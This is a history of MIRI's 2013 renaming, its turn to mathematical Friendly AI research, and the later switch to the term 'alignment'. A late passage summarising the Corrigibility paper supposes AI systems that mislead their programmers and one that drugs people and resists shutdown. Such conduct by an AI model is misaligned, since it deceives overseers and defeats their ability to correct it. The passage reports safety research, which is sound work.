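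One reader doubted that confusion between the institute and Singularity University had ever been a serious problem, having seen only one example online, in a British newspaper. A commenter who evidently worked for the institute replied that almost everyone he spoke to, including nearly every journalist, confused the two unless they knew one of them well. Another commenter had stayed with a friend in the Bay Area who claimed to know many people at the institute but kept naming people the commenter didn't know, because the friend was thinking of Singularity University. These are anecdotes too, but they come from several people and agree with the complaints from before the sale.

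The most sceptical remark was that the institute now sounded technical rather than futuristic but had "the same people, doing the same things". The research was largely unchanged. On the day of the renaming, the Singularity Institute published two conversations with Yudkowsky on its blog, one about an open problem in "Friendly AI" and one about recruiting mathematicians for a Friendly AI team. The staff had changed more. Amy Willey, who had run the Summit, had just left, and Michael Anissimov, who handled public communications, left that month. Muehlhauser attributed Anissimov's departure to the sale of the Summit and to major changes in how the institute communicated with the public.

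Other readers looked up the new acronym. One found a *Star Trek* episode called "Miri", in which a disaster has left only children alive on a planet much like Earth, and the crew must convince the children that they are in danger too. A representative of the institute said they had noticed the episode in the search results but had not read the plot.

### The move to intelligence.org

In its January announcement, the institute promised a new website at intelligence.org before 5 March. It had also tried to get miri.org, which already had an owner. Timelines Wiki dates the new site's first appearance to between 11 and 28 February, based on archived copies, and Muehlhauser announced the site on the 28th.

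MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) explained that the website's new design reflected the shift from "movement-building" to technical research. The home page now prominently featured the institute's research and its research advisors, and separate pages covered how to apply as a volunteer, intern or fellow. Recordings and transcripts of the Summit talks moved to an archive in the "About" section. The designer, Katie Hartman, had also made the Center for Applied Rationality's website.

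The institute changed its name online gradually. By the March 2013 newsletter, email to singinst.org and singularity.org no longer reached the staff. On 4 July, singularity.org still redirected visitors to intelligence.org, but by 4 August Singularity University was running singularity.org. The institute opened a Twitter account as MIRIBerkeley on 4 July and a YouTube account under the same name on 25 October. Its website for volunteers was working under the new name by 10 December, more than ten months after the announcement.

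The institute changed its name on 30 January 2013, though some sources incorrectly date the change to 2012. Timelines Wiki gives 2012 in its summary of the Summits but has the correct date in its detailed chronology. The mistake is easy to make because the institute promised the change in December 2012, and a fundraising post from that month now contains the new name.

A chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) may have added to the confusion, because it lists their affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in a collection of essays with a 2012 copyright. The publisher did not release the collection until 3 April 2013, so the new name was probably a late correction to the proofs. The chapter still gives Muehlhauser's email address at singularity.org, which had stopped working before the book came out.

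## What the institute did differently in 2013 and 2014

In the December 2012 letter announcing the "Pivot to Research", Muehlhauser wrote that the Singularity Institute would spend a much larger share of its money on research in 2013. Years of movement-building had given it a community in which it could find qualified researchers, if it could afford to pay them. The promise was fairly limited, since by its own count the institute had already published more than thirty research papers.

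Four months later, MIRI (2013) gave a simpler account in a post on its strategy for the year. It wrote that it had once worked on research, rationality training and the Singularity Summit, and now did only research. It listed the new name among the past year's events but did not present it as the cause of any of the others.

### Leaving rationality training to CFAR

The institute gave up rationality training earlier than the Summit, and more gradually. Timelines Wiki dates the formal establishment of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to a progress report of 8 May 2012, seven months before the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University. CFAR remained inside the institute for the rest of that year, and the institute could not later separate many of the two organisations' expenses and donations. By January 2013 CFAR was a separate charity that funded itself entirely. Anna Salamon,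 one of the institute's research fellows, left to run it. Some donors who had supported the institute for its rationality work moved their giving to CFAR, as planned.

MIRI still did some of this kind of work. It owned LessWrong, and in 2014 it co-sponsored SPARC, a summer camp that teaches mathematically talented teenagers to apply quantitative thinking to their lives. The camp brought students into contact with MIRI's circle, though it did not teach MIRI's research, and at least one student later showed serious interest in working at MIRI.

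### Why mathematics

The December letter left open what kind of research the institute would do. MIRI decided between January and March 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and with advice from more than twenty outsiders. Until then it had done three kinds of research. *Expository research* explained existing ideas clearly, *strategic research* asked how AI would develop and what people could usefully do about it, and *Friendly AI research* worked on the design of a safe self-improving system. MIRI chose Friendly AI research, and focused on the problems that researchers could already state mathematically. It postponed problems that were still philosophical, such as how to extrapolate human values.

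MIRI gave several reasons. Few people could do good strategic research, and newcomers found it hard to catch up because much of the earlier analysis existed only in conversation. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side of Friendly AI, so MIRI had an advantage there. And a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's opinions about AI. MIRI was pleased that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of its first mathematical result within hours of the draft appearing online.

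MIRI reduced its outreach partly because it thought others could do it better. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had begun to speak publicly about the same dangers, and they had far more prestige than MIRI. MIRI also doubted that more publicity would achieve much.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky spoke more freely on 27 October 2013, in a discussion with three sceptical outsiders recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Muehlhauser said he had favoured strategic research until the start of that year, when he changed his mind. He expected to learn some strategically important things only by trying to build the systems, and he thought technical problems attracted more capable people. Yudkowsky's reason was that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI's mission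 was to "just go do it".

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky therefore wanted the same research for partly different purposes. Muehlhauser cared a good deal about academic attention. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing finished safety results to a future AI project that had not cared about safety from the beginning, and he wanted a group that would do the work itself.

### Comparing the years

The table combines the tax returns with MIRI's own reviews. The 2014 expenses figure is an estimate based on the surplus of 16% of revenue in that year's tax return.

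| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1,633,946 | $1,722,383 | $1,127,845 |
| Donations | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 | $1,237,556 |
| Total expenses | $1,314,099 | $702,093 | About $950,000 |
| Research and outreach spending | No split in MIRI's reviews | No split | No split |
| Full-time staff at year's end | No comparable figure | 5, of whom 1 researcher | 3 technical researchers; no total |
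| Research workshops | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Technical papers and reports | No comparable count | 10 | 14 |
| Other papers and chapters | No comparable count | 12 | 5 |
| Published expert interviews | No comparable count | 16 | 54 |
| Singularity Summit | Yes | No | No |

The most striking change in 2013 was the fall in spending. Expenses in 2012 had included a large conference and much of the cost of starting CFAR, neither of which recurred in 2013. Research almost certainly took a larger share of the remaining spending, as Muehlhauser had promised. But the figures do not show that MIRI spent more dollars on research than in 2012, and it may not have, since it had only one full-time researcher at the end of 2013.

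Income is also hard to compare. MIRI reported that its 2013 fundraising grew by about 75% over 2012, counting from March to February because gifts to its winter appeal often arrive late. Its tax returns, which follow the calendar year, show donations rising by about 32%. In earlier years, some supporters had also bought Summit tickets instead of donating. About a third of the money MIRI raised between March 2013 and February 2014 was a single cryptocurrency gift worth about $525,000 from Jed McCaleb, a developer of the Ripple payment system. Muehlhauser later wrote that this gift allowed the research programme to advance faster than he had planned.

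The publication counts can also mislead. In January 2013 MIRI reported that it had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, allowing for some that publishers had delayed. So its most productive year yet for academic papers came before the pivot. Three chapters that its staff wrote in 2011 and 2012 came out in 2013 and raised that year's total. Two of the five non-technical papers for 2014 were also counted among the twelve for 2013, when they were forthcoming or online but not yet in print.

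The technical papers are better evidence of a change. MIRI's list of its Friendly AI publications from 2000 to 2012 contained a few non-technical works such as *Creating Friendly AI*, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers. Muehlhauser's impression was that MIRI had published about as much progress in 2013 as in all those years together. He was judging his own organisation against a low baseline, and seven of the ten items for 2013 were unusually short reports from one workshop. He also thought Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than MIRI and its workshops made that year, but had left most of it unpublished. Even so, the institute had not produced mathematical work at anything like this rate before.

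### The workshops

MIRI built its new programme on small meetings, which it expected to cost about $5,000 each. At first it preferred these to hiring, because it could try several formats and see who did good work before offering anyone a job.

| Workshop | Length | Participants | Subject | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | 1 week | 4 | Truth and probability | A paper on how a system can describe its own beliefs |
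| April 2013, Berkeley | 3 weeks | 12 | As many open problems as possible | Progress on three of them |
| July 2013, Berkeley | 1 week | 8 | Logical omniscience and self-reflective agents | A blog post by Abram Demski |
| September 2013, Berkeley | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory | New test problems and some progress on formalising an existing theory |
| November 2013, Oxford | 1 week | 11 | As in July | Groundwork for the next meeting |
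| December 2013 | 1 week | 13 | As in July | Seven short technical reports |

The four people at the first workshop were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz. Herreshoff, a Stanford mathematics graduate, had worked with the institute occasionally since 2007. Barasz worked at Google and was one of the donors behind that winter's matching fund.

They were trying to get around a limit in logic. In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were false. This limit is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to reason about whether its own beliefs are reliable.

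The group replaced truth with probability. Their system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. Whenever one of those probabilities lies strictly between two limits, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Suppose G is the sentence "the probability of G is less than one half". If the system gave G a probability below one half, it would have to assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If it gave G a probability above one half, it would have to give G a probability of 0, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is exactly one half, and at that value the system can't determine whether its probability for G is slightly below one half. The system avoids the paradox because it can determine its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly.

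The participants thought the week's work was worth one to three papers. Christiano and his co-authors published the core of it as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), and MIRI decided to hold more workshops because of the success.

The institute held the April workshop to find out which problems researchers could make progress on and who was good at working on them. Only five of the twelve participants could stay for all three weeks. Besides Christiano's approach, two lines of work made the most progress. In one, Patrick LaVictoire and others studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If the programs can read each other's code, each can be written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and under suitable conditions both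 find one.

The other line was about what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI plans to replace itself with a successor and must verify that anything the successor proves to be safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same logical system, the AI would have to trust that system's proofs in general. Löb's theorem rules this out, since a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The AI could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in a paper on "tiling agents" in June 2013, and Benja Fallenstein had worked on a way around it at the April workshop.

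Thirty-five researchers took part in the 2013 workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three held a university post at the level of assistant professor or above, and nearly all were under thirty. MIRI received 227 serious applications between June and December. It considered 60 of the applicants promising and brought 23 of them to a workshop that year. About half of those 23 had had little or no contact with MIRI before.

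It had less effect on established academics. Muehlhauser wrote that the most common complaints from the leading researchers he hoped to work with were that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. The workshops also led to less independent research than he had hoped. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) acknowledged that newcomers struggled to contribute at a research workshop without better tutorials and more time to think. MIRI held only one workshop in 2014, in May, mostly or entirely for people who already knew the problems. It focused instead on recruiting and teaching, including the overview of its research that became the December 2014 agenda.

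### The new researchers

Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who wrote that agenda, both came through this programme. Fallenstein, a mathematics student at the University of Vienna who had written about logical uncertainty on LessWrong, became a research associate of the institute in December 2012. Soares worked through several textbooks from MIRI's online list of recommended courses and attended a workshop in 2013, which he could not have done without that preparation. Both became full-time research fellows in April 2014.

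Before they arrived, Yudkowsky was the only full-time researcher on a staff of five. The others were Muehlhauser, his deputy Louie Helm, and two people who ran operations, Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer. Muehlhauser defended this ratio by arguing that administrators are easier to find than researchers and can handle grant applications and event planning for them. But throughout the first year of the pivot, MIRI relied on Yudkowsky and people who visited for a week or two to do its mathematics. Yudkowsky spent most of January to March 2013 on strategic research into the economics of an intelligence explosion.

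Muehlhauser admitted in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) that growth in 2014 had been slower than he wanted. He blamed a shortage of staff to start new recruitment projects. MIRI had also launched MIRIx, a program that paid for independent groups to study its research. By March 2015 there were 14 groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. LaVictoire joined the staff that month as the fourth full-time technical researcher.

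### The outreach that continued

MIRI cut its direct appeals to the public. In 2013 it gave talks about superintelligence at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook, two smaller technology companies and a gathering of effective altruists. Muehlhauser estimated from memory that each talk drew 15 to 50 people, or about 195 in all, whereas a Summit had drawn more than 800.

By the start of 2014 MIRI had decided to do more of what it called indirect outreach, which introduced people to careful reasoning or effective altruism and left them to become interested in AI later on their own. Its best tool was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. The book was his private project, but MIRI kept paying his salary while he wrote new chapters in 2013 and gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening. When somebody first donated or did useful research, Muehlhauser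 usually asked how they had found MIRI, and the book had become the most common answer.

MIRI's earlier movement-building had brought in most of the large donors who were now funding the research that replaced it. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the institute. Of about 35 people who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's essays on *Overcoming Bias* or LessWrong and four named the Harry Potter story. About half said they were excited by the new technical work.

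"Doing one thing" was a fair description of MIRI's priorities, but its activities went beyond mathematics. In 2013 it published 23 analytical blog posts, besides the papers, chapters and interviews in the table, and its staff gave more than a hundred hours of comments on drafts of *Superintelligence*, the book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In April 2013 MIRI had decided to put little effort into expository writing, but by February 2014 Muehlhauser thought such writing was usually worth more per hour than new strategic research. He planned at least four interviews a month, then gave them a lower priority in mid-2014 because they seemed to be yielding less.

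The institute's purpose stayed the same. In April 2013 MIRI still thought that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence would probably be the most significant event in human history and could be catastrophic. Muehlhauser remained in charge of management and Yudkowsky of ideas, and Vassar was still on the board in January 2013.

### Pressure from GiveWell

The institute changed course under criticism from people whose endorsement could have brought it donations. In its 2010 post on the Summit, GiveWell took the risks of AI seriously but did not consider the institute a strong choice for donors. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky made the case at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012), posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He wrote that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, and that the work might make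 an AI catastrophe more likely. He questioned whether its staff and organisation were suited to the task, and rejected the argument that even a small chance of the institute being right was reason enough to support it.

In his first reply beneath the critique, Muehlhauser wrote that Karnofsky's objections were generally either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken on points the institute had never properly argued in writing. He put in the second group Karnofsky's suggestion that people could build AI as a "tool" that would offer answers and leave humans to act. He added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes, and Karnofsky had noted in the critique that the new leadership was trying to address some of his complaints.

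The dates support Muehlhauser. The institute had made organisational effectiveness a priority in August 2011, and by the end of 2012 it had its first comprehensive donor database, better accounting and a system for tracking the cost of major projects. CFAR was announced three days before the critique. Karnofsky may well have hastened these reforms, and MIRI continued to take GiveWell's management advice seriously. In December 2013 it cited GiveWell's view that hiring is a difficult and risky way to grow as a reason not to add operations staff.

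The critique is more likely to have influenced the provisional decision to cut outreach, which came within weeks or months of it, although MIRI later connected that decision only with the offer for the Summit. The critique is a poor explanation for the choice of mathematics, because Karnofsky doubted that the institute's work on Friendly AI was useful or even safe, and MIRI went on to do more of that work.

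He was still unconvinced in October 2013. He opened the discussion with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky by saying that he and the other two visitors often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, though they didn't really know what it was. One of them, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem, or that safety had to be designed into a system from the start. The other, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that having statistical components nobody fully understood necessarily made a system dangerous. These were objections to the new programme itself, which MIRI had adopted without persuading its best-informed critics.

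Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, which gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and published its reasons. Open Philanthropy wrote that the institute had mainly explained and publicised the problems of AI safety before it moved to technical research in 2013. It had asked its own advisers and outside academics to review five results that MIRI considered among its best from 2015 and 2016. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and compared the total to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The reviewers thought more highly of one paper, by Fallenstein and a co-author. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress.

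Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving money anyway concerned the institute's older work. It credited MIRI with writing about the dangers in depth from 2001, when few others did, and with helping to start CFAR and SPARC. This work came from the years that Muehlhauser had called movement-building. The verdict covers papers from after 2014 and is one funder's view, but it gives some reason to doubt that the institute became productive only when it turned to research.

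### How much followed from the new name

Most of the institute's move to research came before its new name. In August 2011 it ranked research first and the Summit fourth among its priorities. Before 30 January 2013 it had also separated from CFAR, provisionally decided to do less outreach, held its first mathematics workshop and announced the change. Only the choice of mathematics over strategy came in the same months as the renaming, and MIRI's reasons for that choice were unrelated to the name. Open Philanthropy mentioned the new name and the move to research in a single sentence, which could wrongly suggest that the renaming caused the move.

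The sale had more effect than the new name because it freed the staff from running the yearly conference and brought in money. The name change led to a new website and a "relaunch" party in April 2013, which about 65 people attended, most of them close friends of MIRI. The website drew 28,613 visitors a month in 2013, nearly twice as many as singularity.org had, though the new site also carried new research.

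Muehlhauser had hoped that a neutral name would make researchers more comfortable joining. It may have done so for some applicants who had never dealt with the institute before, but MIRI did not report asking them. Fallenstein, however, had become a research associate before the name changed.

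## "Friendly AI" after the renaming, and the arrival of "alignment"

The institute changed its name in January 2013, but its staff kept writing about "Friendly AI" for almost 21 more months. They then switched to "aligned" within a few weeks in the autumn of 2014. MIRI had given its supporters several reasons for the new name, but it seems to have given none at the time for the new term. The people involved have left conflicting accounts of where the term came from.

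### One workshop, two names

In its December 2012 newsletter, the Singularity Institute reported on the previous month's four-person mathematics meeting under the heading "A Week of Friendly AI Math at the Singularity Institute". On 7 March 2013, MIRI (2013) described the same meeting as "(what we now call) the 1st MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection". The two reports give different end dates for the meeting, one 17 November and the other 18 November.

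Each title suited its readers. The December newsletter launched a fundraising campaign, and most recipients probably knew what "Friendly AI" meant. By March MIRI was about to bring a larger group of researchers to Berkeley, and a mathematician could list a workshop on logic and probability on a CV without having to explain it. MIRI did not say it chose the titles for this reason, but it had chosen its own name on similar grounds five weeks earlier.

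In its April strategy for 2013, MIRI still used "Friendly AI research" for the kind of work it had decided to concentrate on, so the new title did not begin a general move away from the term "Friendly AI".

The institute had never used a single term for every audience. In the January 2013 newsletter, MIRI told donors about its fund for "Friendly AI researchers". The same newsletter included the abstract of Muehlhauser's upcoming Stanford talk, in which he called for "AI safety research" to outpace AI capabilities research. A month earlier the institute had awarded a $1,000 prize for work on "safe architectures or goals" for advanced AI.

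### Later changes to the evidence

Most of MIRI's writing from these years survives on its own website, where the staff could edit it and sometimes did. The January 2013 newsletter is dated the 9th, three weeks before the renaming, but opens with "Dear friends of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". The new name also appears in a radio programme's summary of an interview with Anna Salamon, which the newsletter reproduces, although the broadcaster can hardly have known the name. Somebody probably used find-and-replace to change the old name throughout the page.

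The December 2012 newsletter still has the old name, but it has since been edited. It includes a note that one of the papers it describes rests on a dataset error, with a link to a page on the website of AI Impacts, which did not launch until August 2014. MIRI has also retitled its 2014 agenda. The agenda's web page, MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists the main report under this later title with the date 2014, while the accompanying bibliography keeps the original "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".

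Later histories can also mislead about when the term appeared. Timelines Wiki describes a document from 2000 as being about an AI's "human-aligned goals" and lists "AI alignment research" among MIRI's activities in 2013, but both phrases are the compilers' own. A reader who searched the timeline for "aligned" would date the term more than a decade too early.

Copies that outsiders made at the time are more reliable for exact wording. One is an email containing MIRI's blog feed for 13 January 2014. Nearly a year after the renaming, the feed was still titled "The Singularity Institute Blog" (MIRI, 2014), apparently because nobody had updated the title.

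The edits have a limited effect on the evidence for the history of "Friendly AI". People who revise old pages usually replace an abandoned term with a current one, and would have little reason to do the reverse. If "Friendly AI" appears on a dated page, MIRI almost certainly used the term then. Its absence from a page is weaker evidence that MIRI wasn't using it.

### "Friendly AI" in 2013 and 2014

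On 5 June 2013 Muehlhauser published *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*, a blog post for donors who wanted to do as much good as possible. He started from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's thesis that what matters most is how our descendants develop over millions, billions or trillions of years. Muehlhauser argued that if people build a machine superintelligence, nearly all their influence on that future will come through the values they give it. Research on how to give it good values could therefore be worth far more than most other charity.

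Beckstead suggested a version of the argument in numbered steps, without necessarily endorsing it. Muehlhauser thought the most doubtful step was the premise that Friendly AI research was the most promising way to improve the outcome. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had only begun to describe which open problems counted as Friendly AI research "in his view". MIRI was therefore asking people to fund research whose scope still depended largely on Yudkowsky.

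In a note to the post, Muehlhauser explained the mission statement that he and Yudkowsky had agreed on for MIRI's bylaws early that year. The statement does not contain "Friendly", but they had disagreed about who should build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or a group much like it, building one. Muehlhauser hoped this would not be necessary, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit had much chance of being first. They compromised on the "as necessary" clause, which MIRI repeated in its tax return for 2013. The institute's tax returns had not used "Friendly" since 2007, so the bylaws are poor evidence that it was giving up the term in 2013.

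*Greetings from the Executive Director*, dated 11 July 2013, listed what MIRI had published that year. Two of the six blog posts had "Friendly AI" in their titles, but so did none of the six research papers, which had titles such as "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" and "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma". If MIRI was using the term less, it was doing so in the work it most wanted academics to read.

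In conversation it was still the normal term, and Muehlhauser used it in the strategy discussion of October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's record.

Two months later, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) used the term "Friendly AI" in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, an essay for *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers. The journal put it online on 17 December 2013, and MIRI announced it the next day in *New Paper* (2013). Outside its title, the essay uses the term only once, in inverted commas and after an explanation in ordinary words. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued that people will create their own successors, and so may be able to influence the successors' goals and "make them friendly to our concerns".

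Muehlhauser and Bostrom did not want to fix present-day values in a machine permanently. They pointed out that if the ancient Greeks had done this, the result would look tragic to people who regard the end of slavery as moral progress. Like Yudkowsky in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, they suggested having the machine work out what wiser people would value. In their essay, a system was Friendly because of its goals. They treated confinement, such as keeping an AI off the internet, as a separate measure that might serve as an extra precaution during development.

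MIRI still used the term "Friendly AI" officially in autumn 2014. On 18 October, in *New paper* (2014), it presented *corrigibility* as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. MIRI called Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares its "Friendly AI research team".

The best evidence for when the term changed comes from Rob Bensinger of MIRI. In a LessWrong discussion called *When was the term AI alignment coined*, he reported that drafts of the research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and used "aligned AI" by 20 November. He was writing years later, but he appears to have checked the drafts rather than relied on memory. Before the switch, MIRI had also used phrases like "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

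| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Newsletter | "A Week of Friendly AI Math" |
| 7 March 2013 | Report on the same meeting | "Logic, Probability, and Reflection" |
| 5 June 2013 | Post for donors | "Friendly AI research" |
| 11 July 2013 | List of the year's work | "Friendly AI" in two of six blog titles and none of six paper titles |
| 17 December 2013 | Essay in *Think* | "Friendly AI" in the title and once in the text |
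| 18 October 2014 | Announcement of *Corrigibility* | "Friendly AI research" |
| 23 October 2014 | Draft of the agenda | "Friendly AI" |
| 20 November 2014 | Draft of the agenda | "aligned AI" |
| December 2014 | Published agenda | "aligned" |

### Where "alignment" came from

"Align" is an ordinary verb, and people used it for values and conduct long before MIRI did. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, points to "Aligning actions", a 1976 sociology article by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt. An early use of the word is therefore weak evidence of who first made "alignment" the name of the problem MIRI worked on, which is harder to establish.

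Yudkowsky and Soares have claimed that the 2014 paper on corrigibility they wrote with others "also introduced the term 'AI alignment problem'". They made the claim in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the 2014 paper, they said, they had called it the "friendly AI problem" and others had called it the "control problem".

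*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives this claim little support. It introduces "corrigible" as a new term and lists four things that a corrigible system must do. It does not use "AI alignment problem" in the abstract, the introduction or the definition of the subject, where authors naming a field would normally put it. It uses "aligned" only as an ordinary adjective.

One example is in their argument against simply penalising an AI for deceiving its programmers. If the system would still gain by misleading them, it has a reason to look for influence that the penalty does not cover. Even if it found nothing, they argued, the search alone would show that the system's interests "aren't aligned with the programmers'". Elsewhere they wished for a system that understood it might be flawed and was "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations".

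This text was published for a January 2015 workshop, and the version MIRI released in October 2014 may have differed. But MIRI announced the October version as Friendly AI research, which would have been an odd way to introduce a replacement for the term. Yudkowsky and Soares may have been thinking of the agenda that Soares and Fallenstein published two months later, in which they did define "aligned".

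Bensinger credited the term to Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whose textbook had mentioned Friendly AI in 2009. Bensinger remembered Russell suggesting "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as a name for the problem. Another participant in the same discussion recalled Yudkowsky saying that Russell had named the "value alignment problem" and that MIRI's term came from that name.

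Russell was certainly using the word in public by late 2014. In *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay of 14 November for the website Edge, Russell (2014) warned about machines that are very good at making decisions. In a passage quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), he wrote that the utility function a designer has to give such a machine, which it uses to rank outcomes, may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race".

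The LessWrong user davidad gave a different version in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. He traced the term to "the value alignment problem" in Russell's November essay, and thought Bensinger had picked it up there and Yudkowsky had adopted it in 2015. This is unlikely, because only six days separate the essay from the drafts that already had "aligned AI", and MIRI had written about systems "reliably aligned" with their programmers' intentions before it switched terms. A private suggestion from Russell earlier in 2014 fits the dates better.

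But when a participant in Bensinger's discussion asked Russell about the term at an event, he said he had not coined the name of the problem. This is compatible with Bensinger's account, since Russell could have recommended a phrase he had not invented. Davidad found an earlier use of "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, but he could not tell whether Russell knew of it.

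Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, is a less likely source of the term "alignment". Bostrom called the general problem "the control problem" and divided the possible solutions into limiting what a superintelligence can do and shaping what it wants. MIRI's staff knew the book well from commenting on drafts, but chose another term. In their 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares objected that "control" sounds like building an AI that wants bad things and then forcing it to behave.

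Most likely, then, Russell proposed the word and MIRI made it the name of a field. The evidence for this is mainly Bensinger's memory, supported by the dates of the drafts. Nobody has produced a letter or email from 2014 in which Russell suggests the word.

### From "value alignment" to "alignment"

MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's phrase "value alignment". According to Bensinger, it did so to keep people from mistaking *value learning*, the problem of getting a system to learn what it should care about, for the whole of alignment. He also thought "value alignment" suggested that people and machines both have values that must be brought into agreement. People normally speak of human values and a machine's goals, and Yudkowsky had long reserved "values" for what humanity truly prefers.

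Russell used "value alignment" to mean something close to value learning. In undated slides with that heading, which the Future of Life Institute has put online, he proposed that a machine should begin with broad uncertainty about what people want and explore cautiously. It could learn from the vast record of what people do and how others react. He acknowledged that people are inconsistent and weak-willed and that their values differ between cultures. But he thought even fairly simple machines would need some grasp of human values to work among people.

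*Corrigibility*, by Soares and colleagues, concluded that uncertainty about its goals does not by itself make a system willing to accept correction. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, and let it learn from people what satisfies them. They expect to be able to correct any alarming behaviour by telling the system that they are dissatisfied. The system might instead study whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, start drugging them, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. It would have learned exactly as its programmers intended, but they would have told it to learn the wrong thing.

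If the programmers can make a mistake at that level, a research programme has to cover ways of correcting the system as well as teaching it. "Value alignment" seemed to refer only to teaching. This explains why MIRI preferred plain "alignment" to "value alignment", but "Friendly AI" could also have covered both.

### Why MIRI gave up "Friendly"

In 2014, no one at MIRI seems to have published a reason for the change. The people best placed to give one mostly explained other choices of wording in later years. Bensinger, writing in 2017 or later, explained why MIRI preferred "alignment" to "value alignment", and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares explained why they disliked "control". Muehlhauser, who was in charge at the time, does not appear to have discussed the change.

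Some later recollections from MIRI's side come closer. According to these, by 2014 both MIRI and Russell wanted a new term for "the Friendly AI problem" because the field was becoming established. This is plausible, but it leaves out what was wrong with the old term, and Soares has said that an account like this did not quite match his memory.

Outsiders have been more direct. The Language Log post quotes a reader called Sniffnoy, who thought Yudkowsky switched terms because "friendly AI" meant something rather different from its plain meaning, which confused people. The blogger agreed and cited a 2016 essay in which Yudkowsky used "alignment", but the essay confirms only that he changed terms, not why.

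At least one reader reacted as MIRI might have hoped. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum under *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the reader said the institute's earlier talk of "friendly" and "unfriendly" machines had seemed "silly and anthropomorphic", which made its scenarios seem implausible. The reader now found the claims more convincing, partly from having learned more and partly because MIRI had become better at explaining itself.

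That is one person's reaction, but it matches the objections LessWrong users raised in 2012 to putting "Friendly" in the organisation's name. MIRI was also preparing an agenda for researchers who had never read its older work. The most probable reason for the change is that "Friendly" made a bad first impression on those researchers. This is an inference from the audience and the timing, and MIRI never confirmed it.

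### The case for the old term

The word "Friendly" made the field's purpose clear. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky defined the field by its results, as the study of how advanced AI systems could benefit people and avoid harming them. "Aligned" only describes a relation, so somebody still has to specify what the system is aligned with. Over a few months in 2014 and 2015, MIRI and Russell gave different answers, including the programmers' intentions, the values of the human race and human interests. A system that faithfully served a cruel programmer would be aligned with the programmer's intentions, but no one at the institute would have called it Friendly.

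Replacing "Friendly AI" with "alignment" did not make it easier to decide whose values should count. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* argued that people's values diverge, so no AI could be aligned with all of them. The same objection applies to a machine meant to be friendly to everyone, and Yudkowsky had tried to answer it with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

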